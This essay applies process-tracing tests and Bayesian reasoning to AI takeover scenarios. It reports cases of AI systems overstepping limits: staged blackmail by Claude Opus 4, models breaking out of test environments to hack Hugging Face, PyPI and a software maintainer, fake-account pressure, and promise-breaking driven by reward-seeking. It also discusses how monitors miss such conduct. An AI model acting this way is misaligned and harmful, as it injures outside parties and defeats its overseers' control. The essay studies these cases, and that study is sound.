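Suppose a reader gives a scenario a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that the scenario has a 95% chance of passing a hoop test if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Passing multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the credence to about 15%. Failing multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one-eighth, which cuts it to about 1.4%. For a smoking-gun test, the chance of passing might be 20% if the scenario is true and only 2% if it is false. Passing then multiplies the odds by ten and raises the credence to about 53%, while failing lowers it only to about 8%. The table adds invented figures for the other two tests, with the same starting credence.

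| Test | Chance of passing if true | Chance of passing if false | Credence after a pass | Credence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Smoking-gun | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 84% | 0.6% |

With these figures, passing the hoop test raises the credence hardly more than passing the straw-in-the-wind test. But Mahoney shows that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. His example is the claim by Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, women there should be comparatively literate and long-lived, and they are. Few other Indian states could have passed this test, so the result is good evidence. If only 20% of false hypotheses would pass the hoop test in the table, passing it would raise the credence to about 35%.

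Smoking-gun tests vary in a similar way. Widespread severe undernutrition in Kerala would have proved that people there eat too little, but it was comparatively rare. Since severe undernutrition was common in much of India, its rarity in Kerala counts heavily against the claim.

Two people can also use these numbers to find where they disagree. If one thinks a false scenario would pass the smoking-gun test 2% of the time and a sceptic thinks 10%, a pass raises the first person's credence to 53% but the sceptic's to only 18%. Nobody can measure these probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and a figure such as 53% looks far more precise than it is. But the two people still learn that they should be arguing about how often harmless AI systems produce the same evidence.

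### When there is no outcome to explain

Process tracers ask whether X caused Y in a particular case. Mahoney considers it a basic requirement that both occurred. Many of the best tests also rely on traces that an event left behind. Historians know that Abraham Lincoln existed, for example, because nothing else could explain the hundreds of thousands of records of his life. A future catastrophe has left no traces, so an author who applies the four tests unchanged to such an event is relying on the reputation of a method designed for events that have already happened.

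One part of Mahoney's logic also applies to future events. If a cause is necessary for an intermediate step, and that step is necessary for the outcome, then the cause is necessary for the outcome. For example, if a particular takeover requires an AI system to escape, and the escape requires permission to start programs on outside servers, then withholding the permission prevents that takeover.

Showing that a chain of events is sufficient to produce the outcome is much harder. A medical examiner can say that a knife wound was sufficient to cut the jugular vein and that the cut was sufficient to cause death, because examiners have seen many such deaths. Nobody has comparable experience of the last steps of an AI takeover.

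Some writers avoid the problem by denying that scenarios are predictions. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes them as devices for stimulating and disciplining the imagination, and adds that critics should attack particular scenarios rather than the method. A 2016 post on Oxford University Press's blog calls scenario thinking a "creative scaffolding" that helps political scientists find new research questions. This is a fair defence of using a scenario to start a discussion, but not of citing it as a reason to believe that catastrophe is likely.

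*Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) summarises a more ambitious proposal that Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber made in 2000. They thought political science should take evolutionary biology as its model instead of Newtonian physics. A biologist can explain how a species arose without having been able to predict it. Researchers should therefore give up on single predictions and "reason forward". They would construct several possible futures, each with a plausible plot built from causal mechanisms that depend on circumstances, and identify the uncertainties that determine which future occurs.

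Levin and colleagues turned this into a tool for choosing climate policies. They ask whether a measure would be hard to reverse from the start, whether support for it would become entrenched, and whether it would spread to more people. Like Stix and colleagues' recommendations on AI permissions, the tool is meant to guide action and doesn't produce a probability.

Forward reasoning gives an author a disciplined way to write a scenario, but researchers still have to compare the scenario with evidence. They can do this before the outcome occurs by examining early steps that have already happened, checking dated predictions when their dates arrive, and studying near misses.

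### Early steps

When an early step in a scenario has already occurred, in a laboratory or in ordinary use, researchers can trace its causes as they would those of any other past event. The experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about such steps, but the hypothesis being tested must be limited to the step that occurred. For example, researchers can use logs to establish that training taught a model to mislead its graders, and why, but not that the model would go on to seize power.

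The effect on the whole scenario is easy to calculate if the scenario cannot happen without the step:

P(scenario | step) = P(scenario) / P(step)

Someone who gave the scenario 10% and the step 50% should raise the scenario's probability to 20% on learning that the step has occurred, but only to about 11% if they had given the step 90%. This partly explains why the same experiment can alarm one reader and bore another who started with the same credence in catastrophe.

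Evidence of early steps also does little to distinguish the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI systems to misbehave, just as Kokotajlo and colleagues do, but they expect people to notice early. Another example of misbehaviour therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between their view and a takeover story. Evidence about how long a system misbehaved before anyone noticed would be much more useful.

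### Dated predictions

Stein, Barnett and colleagues (1998) tried forward reasoning on a live conflict in *Five scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian relationship in 2002*. The fourteen scholars included three of the four who wrote the proposal of 2000. They chose a date far enough away to be uncertain but close enough for them to check their reasoning. They asked whether there would be violence, a negotiated agreement, more territory for the Palestinians, and Palestinian independence. Two answers to each question gave sixteen possible outcomes. They thought every outcome without violence was unlikely, which removed eight, and they ruled out three more. For the remaining five, they described paths and usually listed the assumptions behind each. They published all this in advance so they could not later misremember what they had expected.

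One of their paths led to an independent Palestinian state without a negotiated settlement. In it, Yasser Arafat would declare independence on 4 May 1999 if talks stayed deadlocked. The talks were deadlocked by then, but Arafat postponed the declaration, so the path failed a hoop test. This weakened the case for the endpoint much less, because the group had described a second path to the same outcome, in which Israel first separated from the Palestinians on its own initiative.

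Another path had a Labor government under Ehud Barak negotiating a two-state solution. Barak won the 1999 election, but by 2002 there was no agreement and the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, was in its second year. The group had assumed that Barak would have a comfortable Jewish majority in parliament and that violence would not rise substantially. But his coalition fell apart just before the Camp David talks of July 2000, and the uprising began that September. Because the group had published these assumptions beforehand, a defender can fairly say that the path was never properly tested. That defence would be very weak if someone had first proposed the assumptions in 2002.

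The group's general expectation of violence was right. But their method also called for a list of early indicators for each scenario, which they had not yet made when they published. People who write AI scenarios could easily do better by stating which events in the next year or two would count against their scenarios.

The common objection that today's AI systems cannot do something a scenario requires refutes the scenario only if its author predicted that the capability would exist by now. Suppose an author predicts that AI systems will acquire a certain skill between 2025 and 2034, with each year equally likely, and a rival predicts they never will. The probability that the skill would still be missing at the end of 2026 is 80% if the author is right and 100% if the rival is. Someone who began with 10% credence in the author's view and 90% in the rival's should therefore lower the 10%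 only to about 8%. If the skill is still missing at the end of 2033, that credence should be about 1%, and if it is still missing at the end of 2034, the prediction has failed.

Dubber and Lazar acknowledged in 2025 that the agent in their story did not yet exist, so its absence that year does not count against their scenario. It would count seriously against a prediction that such an agent would exist by 2024. A prediction with no date cannot fail this test, but it gains little support when the capability arrives, because almost any arrival time would have fit it.

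We should also credit a successful prediction to the right hypothesis. *AI 2027* has predicted the pace of progress well, but that does little to support its account of a takeover, because someone who expected equally fast progress and no takeover would have made most of the same predictions.

### Near misses

A near miss is a past event in which the disaster did not happen, so process tracing applies to it in the usual way. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, for example, Britain and France confronted each other over rival claims to the Upper Nile but settled the dispute without fighting. Collier notes that the political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Andrew Bennett both use the crisis to test explanations of why democracies do not fight each other.

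Nina Tannenwald's work on why the United States used nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War, but not in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf War of 1991, is a closer parallel. Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo held policymakers back. Some of the evidence comes from officials who objected to the taboo. Their complaints are more convincing than praise would be, because officials who wanted to use the weapons had no obvious reason to invent an obstacle. The political scientist Nathaniel Beck rejects the whole approach, arguing that policymakers' accounts of their own decisions are sometimes just stories. Beck has a point about the sources, but an investigator can check what officials said against what they did and what their opponents said.

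An investigator could trace an AI incident in the same way, by establishing what the system did, who noticed, what stopped it, and what would probably have happened otherwise. The incident supports people who trust ordinary safeguards if an automatic cut-off worked as designed, but supports their opponents if an engineer happened to look at the right screen. Beck's warning also applies to AI incidents. An AI system's explanation of its own behaviour may be as unreliable as a politician's, and logs are better evidence.

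The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are an obvious candidate for such a study, but calling that incident a near miss for a catastrophe assumes a good deal. Investigators could learn about the steps up to the point where people halted the agents, but much less about what would have happened if nobody had.

### Where the tests go wrong

The arithmetic treats a hypothesis and its denial as the only two possibilities. Researchers who use the tests often also treat evidence for one explanation as evidence against its rival. According to Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, existing guidance covers only mutually exclusive explanations, which are "exceedingly rare" in social science. Two causes may contribute independently or produce the outcome together. In Tannenwald's case, American forces were also badly prepared for a limited nuclear war, but the taboo may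 be one reason why nobody prepared them, in which case evidence of poor preparation doesn't count against the taboo.

Growing dependence on AI is part of gradual disempowerment, and it also makes AI harder to shut down in a takeover. Evidence of growing dependence may therefore support both stories, even though they are presented as alternatives.

"No takeover" also covers several very different futures. Suppose engineers catch an agent copying itself to an outside server. This might have a 20% chance of happening in a world headed for takeover, where a capable system might wait or avoid detection, and a 2% chance in a world where AI stays weak. If these were the only two possibilities, the event would look like a smoking gun for takeover. But it might have a 50% chance in a world where AI becomes powerful and safeguards work, because engineers there catch most attempts. If the two safe worlds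 are equally likely, the average chance of the event without a takeover is 26%, and a 10% credence in takeover should fall to about 8%. These figures are invented, and others would reverse the result. But anyone who presents a caught attempt as strong evidence of coming catastrophe needs to have considered a world where engineers routinely catch such attempts.

A simpler mistake is to treat related pieces of evidence as independent. Six independent straws in the wind, each of the strength given in the table, would together outweigh the smoking gun. But six articles about one experiment count as a single clue. Six experiments with the same model and a similar set-up are probably worth more than one experiment, but much less than six independent ones.

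People also write tests after seeing the evidence. Mahoney accepts that a researcher, like a detective, may find a clue first and devise the test afterwards. More recently, Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman have used Bayesian reasoning to defend going back and forth between theory and evidence. They are right in principle, because the likelihood ratio is the same whichever came first. In practice, though, someone who knows what happened will tend to exaggerate how strongly the theory predicted it, and can adjust the theory to fit without saying so. This is a particular risk for scenario authors, who often revise their stories as events unfold. Keeping the old versions public, as Stein and colleagues did, is an easy remedy.

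Doubly decisive evidence will be even rarer for a future catastrophe than it is in ordinary social science. Holmes could combine weaker tests because the death had already happened and he had few suspects. An author writing about the future cannot list every way events might turn out, so eliminating a few alternatives proves little. The evidence that would settle the matter, such as an AI system that had already defeated every attempt to stop it, would come too late to use.

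## What experiments and incidents show about the early steps

Researchers have evidence about the early steps of a takeover scenario, in which an AI system does something nobody authorised. In 2025 and 2026 they produced such behaviour in experiments, and in several tests AI systems broke into the computers of real organisations. Logs and public reports show most of what the systems did. It is much less clear why they did it, and the answer affects how far we should expect such behaviour to go.

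### Three explanations of the same behaviour

The test itself may cause the behaviour. A system might attack a company because it treats the company as a fictional part of an exercise. Or the testers might provoke the attack by setting a task with no solution, switching off safeguards and asking the system to hack something. In either case, the test would be poor evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary use.

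Alternatively, the system may pursue its task recklessly, giving too little weight to the harm it causes. It might steal a password because the task seems to need one, but it would have no use for the password afterwards.

A takeover story like Carlsmith's needs a stronger claim, that the system seeks power as a general strategy. Such a system would gather access, money or influence because they help with many goals, including goals its developers never gave it. Stealing a password counts as power-seeking whatever the motive, but a system with this strategy, unlike a merely reckless one, would also seek power when its task gave it no reason to.

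The three explanations predict different behavior. If the system believes its target isn't real, it should stop when it learns otherwise. A reckless system should carry on even then, but its actions should serve the task, and it should stop if someone lets it give up. A general power-seeker should also seek power in unrelated tasks, try to keep what it has gained, and avoid or resist being stopped.

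These rival explanations can overlap. An impossible task may bring out a recklessness that the system already had, just as a badly designed junction brings out bad driving. Evidence that a test was provocative therefore doesn't rule out recklessness in the system.

### Experiments on what a model is aiming at

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which AI agents turn against the organisation that uses them. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study's main finding was that Claude Opus 4 resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage when its assigned goal conflicted with the strategic direction of the company deploying it. It did so even after explicitly acknowledging that the acts were unethical.

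This acknowledgement bears on Thorstad's view that moral understanding will constrain capable systems, because the model had that understanding and acted against it. But the finding does little to distinguish between the three explanations. The researchers had staged the conflict, so the behaviour could be an artefact. The blackmail served an assigned goal, which is consistent with recklessness, but a general power-seeker might well have done the same.

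*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment that separates two motives more cleanly. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The team at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what the model believed about the grader.

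Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

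The models were checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewards task completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint, but only by about 2 for the early one. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

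Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. At four points in the training run, they set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Better learning alone should have changed the results for all the conflicts.

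The team also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority, to see whether it would identify that authority. It usually did. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, and they may be right, since the original model already favoured the grader.

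A model that cared only about finishing its task would break the promise regardless of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint mostly kept the promise once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents described leaders who wanted the task done, so it was following the grader more than the task. "Reckless pursuit of the task" may therefore often mean reckless pursuit of whatever the system expects to earn a good score.

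The experiment provides less evidence about general power-seeking. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another aim, such as future influence. Both would behave the same way while a grader is present. The percentages also come from intermediate checkpoints without safety training, so they do not describe any finished model.

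The result also shows that artefacts can produce good behaviour as well as bad. If a model is honest because it expects a test to reward honesty, a clean test result should reassure us less.

### Measuring the steps separately

Most experiments study one kind of misbehaviour at a time. Huang and colleagues tried to combine them by splitting loss of control into three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring. They divided these into 13 aspects, including power-seeking, cyber skills and deception, and measured them with 29 sets of tasks. Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the product:

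loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

The overall score is the product of three factor scores, on the assumption that all three factors are necessary, so a model with no misaligned motive would score zero however capable it was. The 13 leading models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. A model with equal scores on all three factors would need about 0.55 on each to reach 0.17. The overall score isn't a probability, and nobody knows what score would correspond to a real loss of control.

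To check whether the score predicts failures, the team built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each. They counted a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitoring model that read the record afterwards did not catch it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 13 models. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the team compared individual scenarios.

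A correlation of 0.84 is high, but the scenarios often give the agent a motive. In one, the agent's instructions tell it to keep a hidden copy of a malicious program before deleting the original. Another describes fights over computing resources as normal and then leaves the agent short of memory. So the failure rate partly measures how readily a model goes along with a harmful suggestion. That matters for safety, but it can't show how a harmful aim would arise without such a suggestion, which is the part of Carlsmith's argument that most needs evidence.

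The separate measurements are more informative than the product. On average, the models scored 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes recognising that they are being monitored, but only 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. So they usually recognised their circumstances but acted on that knowledge much less often. Capability alone would have been a poor predictor of failure, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to evasion.

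The researchers also intervened on the factors, which tests a mechanism better than a correlation does. Further training aimed at the motives on which Qwen3.5-27B scored worst cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from this model cut the rate to 30% by itself, and the two measures together cut it to 22%. Both factors therefore seem to play some causal role in the simulated failures, although more than two-thirds of the failures remained with both measures in place.

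### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, left a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that they did this to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

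The theft was serious, but its aim was narrow. Test answers are useful for little besides passing the test, so a system seeking power in general would have had more valuable things to take from Hugging Face. A system whose goal was the task itself would have tried to solve it. The incident looks most like the pursuit of a score, the motive that Højmark and colleagues measured.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and in August it found a fourth. It examined all four in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. They arose in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must retrieve a secret piece of data from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because the test environment was misconfigured.

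In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its practice target shut down, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

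The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, although its models had internet access by design. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

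These cases give some evidence about how long misbehaviour lasts before anyone notices. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and AISI's staff caught their incident through a routine sign of trouble. Anthropic's own monitoring was slower than PyPI's defences. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after another company's disclosure had prompted a search. Mythos 5's run on PyPI ended because the session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

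Anthropic later tested newer monitors on the same records. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but a set of monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

The artefact explanation has obvious support here. The programmer Simon Willison points out that AISI deliberately gave the models internet access in its tests and that the developers' cyber safeguards were off, and he calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising". According to Cyber Daily, AISI admitted that its tasks were misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation, but it withdrew that account after a fuller investigation.

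Anthropic also extended its search to about 481 million records, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. We should expect this result if only hacking exercises trigger such attacks, but the result would be a little surprising if the models sought power whatever their task.

### What happened when the model learned that its target was real

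*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer in the AISI incident because it mistakenly thought the maintainer was fictional. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the older part of a model's record. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

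The researchers added up to 16 such statements, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, regardless of the number. In separate runs, they paused to ask the model about the maintainer. After about four added statements, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise.

This is the most important result for choosing between the three explanations, because if a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have reduced it. The model was also not unusually foolish, since six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

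Anthropic found something similar in the PyPI case. It replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time with or without the added signs.

The model could also recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the original run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's bad arguments all supported the same conclusion. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding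 assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Both teams conclude that the model misread the evidence because it was motivated to continue the task.

One of Anthropic's results seems to contradict this. When the researchers inserted a line stating plainly that a server was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. AISI's statements were almost as plain but had no effect.

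The most likely reason is timing. Anthropic's line came immediately before the decision, whereas AISI's statements were in a summary that the model might have read many turns earlier. In another Anthropic experiment, which supports this explanation, a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since. The explanation isn't certain, because the incidents and the measures also differ. If it is right, Mythos 5 can fairly be called reckless, because it can act on a clear fact but soon stops taking it into account once it resumes work.

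One weakness of the replays is that they really were simulations, so if Mythos 5 had detected this, continuing the attack would have been harmless and even reasonable. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays for this reason. In a larger evaluation, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%, so the problem is probably minor in its case.

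### Whether the test provoked the attack

Correcting the model's beliefs does not address the other version of the artefact explanation, because AISI's task was still impossible and the model was still in a hacking exercise without its usual safeguards.

In the larger evaluation, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. All eight models faced the same provocation, so the variation in rates must come largely from differences between the models.

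The low figures are hard to interpret. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so they might attack more often if the attack were easier. The newer Anthropic models usually gave the better reason that attacking was out of scope or harmful. But their reasoning also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5's reasoning raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or just recognise the test, a problem one would expect from Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

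Provocation probably contributed to the incidents. Anthropic gave its internal research model a way to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. With that option, the model gave up within four turns every time the practice target shut down, whereas in the original run it had gone on to attack strangers. It is still worrying that a model needs explicit permission to give up, because people often set impossible tasks without realising it.

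Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for attacks this flagrant. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that all their evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, so it can't establish how the same models behave in other work.

### How much of this was power-seeking

Mythos 5 tried to acquire resources during the PyPI incident, when it needed a phone number to register an account and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the model looked for money only because its task seemed to require it. Carlsmith's argument implies that planning systems will notice such opportunities.

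However, the model looked for money in order to make the upload, and the upload was a means of completing the exercise. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide evidence. The AISI case is somewhat different because the model created fake accounts to pressure a stranger, which is plainly deceptive. Järviniemi and colleagues still think its most likely motive was to complete the task, though they call their evidence for the causes relatively indirect.

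Mythos 5's response to an explicit prohibition also suggests that it did not value access for its own sake. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, on top of the 16 statements, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs instead of all of them. A 12% failure rate is far too high for a direct prohibition, but a system that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to attack in the other 22 runs as well, or to look for power elsewhere.

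*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. Such sabotage would fit general power-seeking better, because a system that wanted to avoid future restrictions would have a motive for it. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage.

Results like this are weaker evidence if a power-seeking system might hide its aims. Such a system would obey a clear prohibition and not interfere with safety research as long as it expected to be caught. Weak evidence suggests that Mythos 5's answers depend on its audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic said that operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic calls the effect small, and a habit of telling people what they want to hear would explain it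 as well as strategy would.

Suppose a reader assigns a credence of 40% to the behaviour being an artefact, 40% to recklessness and 20% to general power-seeking, and treats these explanations as mutually exclusive. The reader thinks the probability that the model would keep attacking a target it knew to be real is 10% if the behaviour is an artefact and 80% under either of the other explanations. After AISI's replay, the credences should be about 8%, 62% and 31%. The credence in power-seeking rises even though the replay doesn't favour it over recklessness.

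Now suppose the reader sees an 80% chance that a model will mostly obey a clear prohibition if the behaviour is an artefact, a 60% chance if the model is reckless and a 20% chance if it is a general power-seeker. The second finding then moves the credences to 12.5% for an artefact, 75% for recklessness and 12.5% for general power-seeking. These figures are invented, but they show why quoting the replay result without the prohibition result would mislead people, because the first result alone makes a takeover motive look more likely, while the two together make it look less likely than it did at the start.

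### The findings as tests

The table classifies each finding using terms from process tracing. "Passed" means the finding matches what the explanation predicts. Where a cell for general power-seeking gives two types, the weaker one applies if the system might be hiding its aims.

| Finding | Artefact of the test | Reckless pursuit of the task | Power as a general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in a staged conflict of goals | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, passed |
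| A late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise according to what it thought the grader rewards | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, failed unless "task" includes earning a good score | Straw-in-the-wind, passed |
| Models achieved harmful objectives in simulations that often suggested them | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, passed |
| Two OpenAI models breached Hugging Face to get test answers | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Hoop, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, failed |
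| Anthropic's search found comparable attacks only in hacking exercises | Hoop, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, failed |
| Mythos 5 kept attacking after 16 statements that its target was real | Hoop, failed for a mistaken belief; no bearing on provocation | Smoking-gun if a mistaken belief is the only rival, passed | Hoop, passed |
| Eight models in the same exercises attacked at rates from 0% to 60% | Hoop, failed for provocation alone | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, passed |
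| A clear prohibition stopped most attacks, and permission to give up ended the task | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Hoop or straw-in-the-wind, failed |
| Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in its incidents | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Hoop, passed | Hoop or straw-in-the-wind, failed |
| Four models did no confirmed sabotage of safety research | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, passed | Straw-in-the-wind, failed |

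The rows are not independent, because several concern Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as an outlier, and simulations built on that model's incidents share many of the incidents' features. Incidents at other companies somewhat reduce the concern that one badly trained model accounts for everything. Järviniemi and colleagues mention cases involving models from Meta and Google as well as OpenAI.

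Recklessness best explains the findings in the table, provided that it includes reckless pursuit of a score and that provocative tests made it worse. No finding in the table is conclusive evidence of general power-seeking. Such evidence would be a system that gathered access its task did not need, kept that access after the task ended, and used it for something else.

### The steps that no evidence reaches

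The incidents show that some of the early steps have already happened. AI systems can get into real organisations' computers, sometimes do so without authorisation, and don't reliably hold back when they know that real people may get hurt. This should make takeover scenarios more credible mainly to people who had thought such steps very unlikely.

The next step in Carlsmith's argument is a lasting objective. In these incidents, the aims came from a single exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of other aims. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, each with one copy of a model working alone. They are no evidence that a model would carry an aim of its own from one job to the next, or that many copies would work together towards it.

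There is also no evidence that a system could survive a determined attempt to stop it. Sable avoids such an attempt by working in secret, and the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* does so by winning over the government. The systems in the 2026 incidents stopped when a session expired, when people halted them or, in one case, when the model itself classified its target as out of scope. Misconfigured test environments show that companies make mistakes with their barriers, but not that an AI could defeat barriers that competent people were actively maintaining.

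No experiment or incident bears on how an AI would later gain control of armies, factories or power stations, keep its own machines running without human help, or why people could never recover. Almost none of the evidence concerns gradual disempowerment, which begins with changes in work, tax revenue and dependence on AI. Testing that account would mean studying companies and governments over several years.

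## How added detail changes probability

Nobody has evidence about the later steps of a takeover, so readers judge those steps largely by how an author describes them. Each added detail makes the story less likely to happen exactly as told, but often makes it more believable to readers. People also underrate dangers that nobody has described in detail. The way someone describes an AI catastrophe can therefore make estimates of its probability too high or too low.

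### Why a longer story can seem likelier

The conjunction rule is one of the simplest laws of probability. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

An agent might escape from a data centre with a stolen password or in some other way. Every future in which it escapes with a stolen password is also one in which it escapes, so the more specific claim can't be more probable than the general one.

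*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often break this rule. Its best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so another group saw the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of them still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

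Doctors did no better. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists the case of a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Most ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more probable than partial paralysis. Across five problems of this kind, the error rate averaged 91%.

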